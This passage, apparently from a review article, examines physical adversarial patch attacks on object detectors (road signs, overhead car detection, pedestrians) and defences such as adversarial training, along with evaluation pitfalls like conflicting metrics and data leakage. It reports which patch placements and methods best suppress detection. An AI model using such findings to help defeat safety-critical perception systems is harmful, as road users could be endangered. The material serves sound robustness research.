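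Reconstructed scenes offer less of this variety, but they show real locations. *AdvScene* rendered 2,457 views of each of 28 driving scenes that contained traffic signs. Moving the camera one way from the original viewpoint often weakened the attack more than moving it the other way, because cars pass roadside signs on one side. A simulation that samples viewpoints evenly around a sign would give too much weight to views that drivers never have. *AdvScene*'s scenes are mostly static, and its experiments did not cover weather, shadows or motion blur.

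A tester with a limited budget could use simulation to find the conditions that matter most, then take real photographs under those conditions.

### An aerial test with conflicting results

In June 2026, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reported that broadening the optimisation data with simulated weather did not help an attack. Their target was a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars in overhead images. They compared three ways of producing a patch:

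- optimisation with random changes in geometry and colour;
- the same optimisation with simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and changes of brightness added;
- a random pattern with no optimisation, as a control.

They tried patches on the car's roof, around the car, and on the ground along two sides only. The digital tests used images of a side street, both as photographed and with simulated weather.

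Woo and Lee's main measure was objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. If car $i$ has score $s_i$ without the patch and $s'_i$ with it, the average reduction over $n$ cars is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-s'_i}{s_i}$$

A stronger attack gives a higher reduction and a lower mAP. Without a patch, mAP was 56.2 on ordinary images and 34.2 on those with simulated weather. Each cell below lists results for patches optimised without weather, patches optimised with weather, and random patterns, in that order.

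| Placement and test images | Objectness reduction (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, ordinary | 72.6 / 53.8 / 29.1 | 6.0 / 4.1 / 20.0 |
| Roof, simulated weather | 64.1 / 54.4 / 34.8 | 7.1 / 6.4 / 16.5 |
| Around car, ordinary | 85.5 / 79.4 / 20.7 | 7.5 / 4.9 / 27.3 |
| Around car, simulated weather | 78.0 / 71.8 / 10.7 | 9.5 / 6.6 / 18.0 |
| Two sides, ordinary | 67.4 / 66.5 / 15.7 | 10.9 / 5.5 / 39.7 |
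| Two sides, simulated weather | 62.4 / 59.4 / 28.5 | 13.5 / 12.3 / 28.9 |

Adding weather to the optimisation weakened the attack in all six comparisons when measured by objectness, and Woo and Lee conclude that it does not help. Measured by mAP, however, it strengthened the attack in all six. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, which is true for the large difference between optimised and random patterns but not for the effect of adding weather.

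The best patch placement also depends on the measure. The patch around the car reduced objectness the most, but the roof patch gave a slightly lower mAP in all four comparisons between the two.

The outdoor results cover 7,351 video frames from two sites. Of these, 5,225 show the side street, filmed from the tenth floor of a building, and 2,126 show a car park, filmed from a drone. According to the caption of the results table, the results come from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* reports identical frame counts and results, so the evidence dates from 2021 and the later paper does not replicate it. At 25 frames a second, the frames make up less than five minutes of video, and 1,568 of them show the cars without patches.

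The outdoor measure is the car's average objectness with the patch divided by its average without the patch, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Car and conditions | Side street, roof patch | Side street, patch around car | Car park, roof patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.429 | 0.509 |
| White, parked in sun | 0.285 | 0.748 | 0.746 |
| Grey, parked in shade | 0.255 | – | – |
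| White, parked in shade | 0.197 | – | – |
| Blue, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |
| Grey, moving through sun and shade | 0.343 | – | – |
| White, moving through sun and shade | 0.286 | – | – |

The patch around the car was weaker outdoors than the roof patch on both cars tested with it. It was stronger in Du and colleagues' digital tests, as measured by objectness and average precision, so a digital test can rank placements wrongly. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position disrupt a pattern on the ground, whereas a roof patch stays aligned with the car. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

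The roof patch's results varied widely. On the white car in sunshine, the ratio was 0.285 at the side street and 0.746 at the car park. The two sites differed in viewing height as well as scenery, and each had its own patch. The effect of light is even harder to assess. At the car park, the patch worked best on the only car in the shade, which was also the only blue car. At the side street, where the same cars stood in both sun and shade, the ratio hardly changed for the grey car and fell by about 0.09 in the shade for the white one.

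In Du and colleagues' digital car park test, a random roof pattern reduced objectness by 51%. They did not test a random pattern outdoors, where the optimised patch reduced objectness by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one. The outdoor results are therefore weak evidence that the optimised pattern had any effect beyond covering the roof.

Their outdoor tests also used only patches optimised without weather, so the weather claim has not been tested physically. In their digital tests, adding weather weakened the attack as measured by both average precision and objectness, the opposite of Woo and Lee's mAP result. Both papers give one result per combination, so chance differences between optimisation runs might explain the conflict, and the effect of weather augmentation on these attacks remains unsettled.

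### How two measures can disagree

Suppose a detector finds ten cars, gives each a score of 0.9, and produces no false boxes. One patch lowers every score to 0.2, a reduction of 78%. If no false box scores higher than 0.2, the cars still rank first and average precision stays at 100%. Another patch lowers the scores only to 0.5, a reduction of 44%, but creates ten false boxes with scores of 0.7. Average precision, calculated in the usual way, falls to 50%. A system that ignores boxes below 0.4 would miss every car with the first patch and none with the second.

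*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) criticises average precision because it can stay the same when an attack hides real faces, and because it falls when the detector falsely detects faces in the patch. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, add that mean average precision (mAP) falls when a patch produces split or half-body boxes, as T-SEA's patches do.

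Average objectness also has a weakness, because it doesn't show how many cars the system would miss. A 50% reduction could mean that every car's score fell from 0.9 to 0.45, or that half the cars' scores fell to zero while the rest stayed at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would miss every car in the first case and half of them in the second.

Woo and Lee's table doesn't show which of these effects caused the disagreement. It omits the share of cars detected at the threshold the system would use. A tester should report that share with the patch, with a random pattern of the same size and with no patch, and count false boxes separately. If the threshold is unknown, the tester can follow Du and colleagues, who plotted the detection rate with the patch, relative to the rate without it, over a range of thresholds.

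Average scores and mAP are still useful additional measures. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial detectors, uses average confidence to measure whether a patch hides cars, and average precision where false detections matter. It explains this choice, which makes its results easier to interpret.

Researchers should also state their rule for matching predicted boxes to pedestrians. Cao and colleagues count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person. This suits tests of whether a car would brake, but in a crowd a neighbour's box could overlap a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, who would then not count as hidden.

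### Holding out sites, days and cameras

Many tests split their images at random into one set for optimising perturbations and another for evaluating them. With video, this puts nearly identical frames in both sets. A perturbation may then succeed on the evaluation frames because it fits those particular scenes, which makes the system look weaker than it would on a new feed. A defence trained on the same footage looks better than it is for the same reason.

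An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from different vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. One sign of leakage in that study was unexpectedly high performance in scenarios with little data. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022), splitting medical scans by image rather than by patient or scan volume raised the classifier's score by 0.07 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

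Keeping groups of similar videos on the same side of a data split prevents most near-duplicates from appearing on both sides. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) split 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. They kept each video whole, then used a neural network's features to group videos that looked alike. This reduced near-duplicates across the split by 98.5% compared with a random split, but they measured similarity with the same kind of features they had used for grouping, so the figure somewhat overstates the reduction.

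A grouped split can easily put all the footage of a rare condition, such as fog, on one side. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on wildlife cameras, assigned groups containing the rarest species first so that common species did not fill the evaluation set. A tester could likewise assign groups containing fog or snow first.

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a way to check an existing data split for leakage. The tester copies some evaluation images into the training set and measures the score again. A large rise suggests the original split was clean, but if the score hardly changes, the split probably leaked already.

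For attacks, the most useful groups to hold out are sites, days and cameras. Holding out sites alone may not be enough. Liu and colleagues tested their camouflage at new simulated locations, but in the same kinds of light and at the same distances as before. A tester can first hold out a site while keeping a familiar camera, then hold out a camera at a familiar site, and finally hold out both. If each site has its own camera, a difference in results could come from either one. The six-camera study avoided that problem by photographing a single scene, but it therefore provides little evidence about other places.

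As with video clips, precision depends mainly on the number of independent sites. If true success rates vary between sites with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of at least 10 points with four sites and at least 5 points with sixteen.

Researchers should also report results separately for each condition. In *R-PGA* (2026), a detector's average precision on a model car with one older camouflage was 0.56 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.23 in normal light, 0.64 in strong light and 0.82 in low light. The camouflage was a serious threat in normal light but a minor one in low light, which an operator whose cameras work mostly at night would need to know. Operators can also weight separate results by how often each condition occurs in their own feed, although this cannot account for untested conditions.

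### The case for shared protocols

If two papers use different images, baselines and scoring rules, a higher success rate in one may have nothing to do with the attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes physical tests as often unsystematic and proposes a laboratory protocol with controlled light, life-sized cardboard figures and patches shown on a screen. The protocol makes patches easier to compare, but it lacks the variety of a real street and doesn't capture the effects of printing.

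In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) applied a shared protocol to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran 12 attack methods on 13 models, using the same 832 test cases, which include driving and robot manipulation. They fixed the scoring rule and the attackers' level of access, and generated one wrong answer for each case as the shared target for methods that need one.

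The baselines were essential for interpreting the attacks' success rates. Without any attack, the models answered 32.9% of the questions wrongly. One attack, which changes only local regions of the image, had a reported success rate of 33.0%, so it added almost nothing. Blending the original image with a picture of the wrong answer, with no optimisation, reached 44.8%. Only six of the optimised attacks exceeded that rate.

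Lou and colleagues tested answers about stored scene images, so their rates do not predict results on a live feed. A fixed set of 832 cases can also become a narrow test once attackers and defenders tune their methods to it. A protocol for camera systems could avoid this by regularly replacing the sites while keeping the baselines, scoring and hold-out rules fixed.

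## Broader training data for detectors

Like attackers, developers who harden a detector face distribution shift, because the patches and scenes they choose for training differ from those in deployment. Varied training data help, but the evidence is much stronger for varying patches than for varying streets and weather.

### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average error small. Adversarial training makes the average error small under the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta$:

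$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the model's output on the perturbed image, $y$ is the correct output, and the loss $L$ grows as the two diverge. In practice, the software alternates between computing perturbations that raise the current model's loss and adjusting the model to do better on those perturbed images.

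The developer fixes both $D$, the distribution of images, and $\Delta$, the set of perturbations. The formula does not reward the model for resisting perturbations outside $\Delta$ or for doing well on images unlike those in $D$.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of $\Delta$ matters. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN against small square patches, then attacked it with patterned clothing that covers most of a person. Its average precision (AP) for people was 1.6% and 0.8% against two such patterns, hardly better than an ordinary detector's 0.2% and 0.3%. Even against a patch made by a different method, its AP was 35.4%, lower than the ordinary detector's 37.3%.

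They then added a faint perturbation over the whole image during training, which raised the three results to 24.9%, 19.5% and 72.8%. Concentrating each training patch on the areas where the detector was most sensitive raised them further, to about 60%, 56% and 78%. The training images never contained adversarial clothing, so some robustness carried over to a new kind of attack, but unevenly. Against one of the clothing patterns, the same method reached 55.1% on the detector FCOS but only 16.8% on DN-DETR.

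### Ninety-four kinds of patch

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences, most of which try to find a patch and erase it. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, including squares, circles, cartoons and dogs, and pasted them into photographs from two public collections. Their dataset, APDE, has 94,000 images. Of two earlier patch datasets, one had 60 kinds of patch in 1,011 images and the other had 25 kinds in 9,266 images.

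Without a defence, AP for people averaged 30.7% under attacks meant to hide them. The three best defences raised it to about 76%. One of these, PAD, took roughly 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

The defences helped least against two methods that produce natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to distribution, because these patches differ statistically from the other kinds and defences recognise patches by their resemblance to familiar ones. This is plausible, but the natural-looking patches were also weak attacks, so the defences had less lost performance to recover. Undefended detectors still scored 71% to 73% against them, compared with 34% to 44% against three other methods.

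For the physical test, the researchers photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles, giving 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. They also weakened in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

The 540 frames include only 18 per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle. The effect of distance may also be due more to these patches than to detectors, as Cheng and colleagues warned about older patches.

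PAD was among the best defences in the digital test, but many others overtook it on the photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches. A change of images can therefore weaken the defence as well as the attack. This is a problem for Li, Zhu and colleagues' argument for digital testing, which is that a defence that works digitally should work at least as well outdoors because physical attacks are usually weaker.

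Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on APDE's training images. SAC outlines patches and blanks them out, NAPGuard detects patches, and Ad-YOLO is an object detector with an extra class for patches. The researchers tested the defences on five attack methods from the training images and on two they had left out, AdvCloak and AdvT-shirt. Each cell gives AP for people before and after retraining.

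| Defence | Average of five familiar methods | AdvCloak (left out) | AdvT-shirt (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0% → 73.9% | 4.2% → 71.3% | 34.3% → 64.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6% → 74.2% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 8.2% → 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 76.2% → 85.6% | 52.2% → 73.2% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 15.09 points in AP@0.5 (AP when a box must overlap the person by at least half to count) is the average over all 21 pairs of defence and attack. The gain was 9.6 points on familiar methods and 28.7 on the two left out. The gain on those two was larger mainly because the defences started so low. After retraining, the defences still averaged only 57% on the unfamiliar methods, against 78% on the familiar ones. SAC's jump on AdvCloak accounts for a fifth of the total improvement, and without it the gain on unfamiliar methods would be about 21 points.

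Retraining gave the defences many more images as well as more kinds of patch, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The test patches were also made to fool the detectors, not the retrained defences. In a separate test, attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they targeted got past several of the defences, and got past SAC very easily.

A developer should hold out whole attack methods when testing a detector, just as a tester should hold out whole sites and cameras. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) reported that Ad-YOLO had an AP of 77.8% on unfamiliar people wearing unfamiliar patches, barely below the 79.7% on the training images. But all 200 patches came from one attack method, with ten saved from each optimisation run. When Zheng and colleagues tested the original Ad-YOLO against two other methods, it scored 18% and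 8%.

### When the images change as well

The largest body of evidence on changes in the images themselves concerns classifiers. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 hardened classifiers on 23 kinds of shifted image, including fog, blur, noise and newly collected photographs. For models trained to resist small changes to every pixel, robustness, measured as accuracy under attack, fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet when the images shifted. When the images stayed the same but the type of attack changed, it fell by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet.

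Part of the loss occurs because shifted images are harder to classify even without an attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was right on 93.2% of ordinary images and 70.7% of attacked ones, so the attack succeeded on about 24% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. On shifted images, the two accuracies were 76.0% and 44.4%, and the attack succeeded about 42% of the time, so the model was also less resistant to the attack.

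For most kinds of shift, robustness on the original images predicted robustness on shifted images well, and the relation was nearly linear. Li, Wang and colleagues extended the line to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original images, which would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. This extrapolates far beyond any existing model, so it describes the current trend better than a limit. The trend is particularly poor for fog on ImageNet, where ten extra points of robustness on the original images added only about one point under fog. There were exceptions to the linear relation, such as one method that lost 46 points under random noise, compared with an average of 9.

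These tests give the attacker an advantage, because the software computed a new perturbation for each shifted image, whereas a printed patch has to work on images its maker has never seen. On a live feed, the same shift could weaken both the defence and the attack, but these figures measure only the effect on the defence.

Extra training data improved robustness on both original and shifted images. Synthetic images helped about as much as real ones, except against unfamiliar attacks. Variety alone was not enough, since two methods designed for corrupted images classified 80% and 84% of shifted images correctly, but almost none under attack.

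Adversarial training can even make a model more dependent on features that fail after a shift. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a simple classifier with two features. A core feature always matches the label, such as a bird's shape. A spurious feature usually matches it in the training data, such as water behind a water bird. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly the core and spurious features separate the classes, and let $\tau$ be the relative weight that the classifier gives to the spurious one. Its accuracy is

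$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The plus sign applies when the features agree and the minus sign when they conflict.

With $m_1=m_2=4$, raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.8 barely changes accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings, which stays above 99%, but lowers accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings from 81% to 62%. Accuracy measured on data like the training set would hardly change.

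Whether adversarial training raises or lowers $\tau$ depends on the data. In the analysis, perturbations with a fixed limit on each value reduced reliance on the spurious feature when the training data were moderately biased. When the bias was extreme, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn. The experiments used artificial data, so they don't show which case applies to street scenes. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) cites several studies in which adversarial training helped under shift.

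*ARMOR* provides a more practical example from aerial detection. It hardened a car detector with 780 labelled frames from the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed. The researchers added simulated weather, then patches of random pixels on the cars, and finally a stage that blacked out everything except the cars. The table gives the detector's average confidence in cars that were actually present.

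| Training images | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made for the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With blacked-out backgrounds too | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Simulated weather helped with ordinary cars and somewhat with an old patch, but hardly at all against an attacker who knew the new detector. Blacking out backgrounds helped most, although it made the training images less like the feed. This fits the idea that the detector had relied on surroundings that a patch could exploit. Training only on black backgrounds caused many false detections, so the researchers added the ordinary frames back for the final stage of training.

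The 63 test frames came from the same video as the training frames, so the table mostly measures resistance to patches in a familiar place. When the researchers also added simulated weather to the test frames, the hardened detector's confidence fell to 0.61 against the old patch and 0.54 against the new one.

### Where the extra images come from

Labeling footage usually costs more than recording it, because a camera can record all day but a person has to draw the bounding boxes. The developer's main decision is therefore which images to label.

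A random sample of a fleet's footage shows each condition about as often as the fleet encounters it. This makes it the best basis for estimating everyday accuracy, but it also means the sample has few examples of rare conditions. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that unusual cases make up only a small part of the clips in a driving dataset. If one clip in 200 shows fog, a developer who wants 500 foggy clips would have to label about 100,000 random ones.

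Drift scores can direct labelling towards unusual images. The score that Gabetni and colleagues tested would flag roughly 38% of adverse images and 5% of normal ones. In a set of 100,000 images, of which 5,000 show adverse conditions, it would flag about 1,900 adverse images and 4,750 normal ones, so 29% of the labels would go to adverse images, compared with 5% under random sampling. The 3,100 adverse images it missed would probably be the milder cases, leaving a gap in the training data between normal and severe conditions.

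Another approach is to label images on which two detectors disagree or one has low confidence, then retrain and choose again. This process, called active learning, can take a lot of computing. *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection* (2024) reports that it can be several hundred times slower than choosing all the images once, before training. Active learning also misses errors that both detectors make. If a patch hides a sign from both, their outputs match, so nobody labels the image.

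Developers can also plan recordings in rare weather and new places. This gives the most control, but the collections are often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions one set of real foggy scenes with only 101 images. Even if each image contained one independent object, a measured detection rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Labels may not carry over between sites either, since *ARMOR* points out that each site has its own camera position, height and lighting. Planned recordings also miss combinations that developers didn't anticipate, such as fog at night on a wet road.

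Synthetic scenes need almost no manual labelling, because the software that places each object also records its position. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses neural networks to imitate natural changes in conditions and trains models on the most harmful versions. The resulting models also handled stronger changes than those in training, and the imitating networks worked on new datasets without retraining. However, a detector may learn to handle simulated fog but still fail in real fog. *ARMOR*'s weather results don't show whether this happens, because the test weather was simulated in the same way as the training weather. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that synthetic weather helped a monitor recognise real heavy weather, but recognising fog is easier than detecting objects in it.

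None of these works compares the four approaches at equal labelling cost or measures how each affects resistance to patches. A reasonable plan might be to keep a random sample for measuring everyday accuracy and use most of the remaining labels on flagged clips and planned recordings. Synthetic scenes could cover combinations that are too rare or dangerous to film.

### The cost on ordinary images

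A common objection is that a detector trained for unusual conditions will do worse in normal ones. The evidence supports this for adversarial training of classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened classifiers with ordinary ones. The average loss of accuracy on clean images, relative to ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. Only two hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

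*FrameShield* (2025), which detects unusual events in video, also lost accuracy on clean footage under adversarial training, and the paper describes this trade-off as intrinsic to robust optimisation. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports losses for the adversarial training schemes it reviews for detectors, but also reports that RobustDet, which changes the detector's design, did better than two of those schemes on both clean and attacked images. At least some of the loss therefore comes from the method.

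Other results for detectors show much smaller losses. Ad-YOLO's mean average precision fell by 0.7 points on a standard set of photographs. *PBCAT*'s training lowered AP for people from 96.2% to 95.4% on one set of clean images but raised it from 86.4% to 92.5% on another, which showed computer-generated people in real scenes. Li, Zhu and colleagues say their method slightly lowers accuracy on clean images, and they leave open whether such a loss is unavoidable.

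Training on broader natural data doesn't require the model to resist a worst-case pattern. In *ARMOR*, simulated weather raised confidence on unpatched cars from 0.89 to 0.96. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) searched for the changes of colour and contrast that most confused a digit classifier and added them to its training. Accuracy on the worst changes rose from 12–16% to about 98%, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99%. However, handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn to classify both the altered and ordinary versions.

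A small average loss in performance can also hide a large one in particular conditions. On ordinary side-street frames, *ARMOR*'s hardened detector was slightly less confident about unpatched cars than a detector trained with weather alone (0.92 against 0.96). In footage with motion blur, the gap for unpatched cars was much wider (0.65 against 0.95). The hardened detector was still much more confident about blurred cars with a printed patch (0.59 against 0.23). An operator with a fixed camera might accept this trade-off more readily than one with a fast drone.

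The trade-off also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose hardening makes a detector miss one more ordinary object in 100 but 40 fewer patched objects in 100. Hardening then reduces total misses only if more than about 2.4% of objects carry a patch, which is far more than any road is likely to have. The case for hardening therefore has to rest on the harm an attacker can do by choosing which object the detector misses, and it is much stronger for a stop sign at a busy junction than for a parked car in a traffic count.
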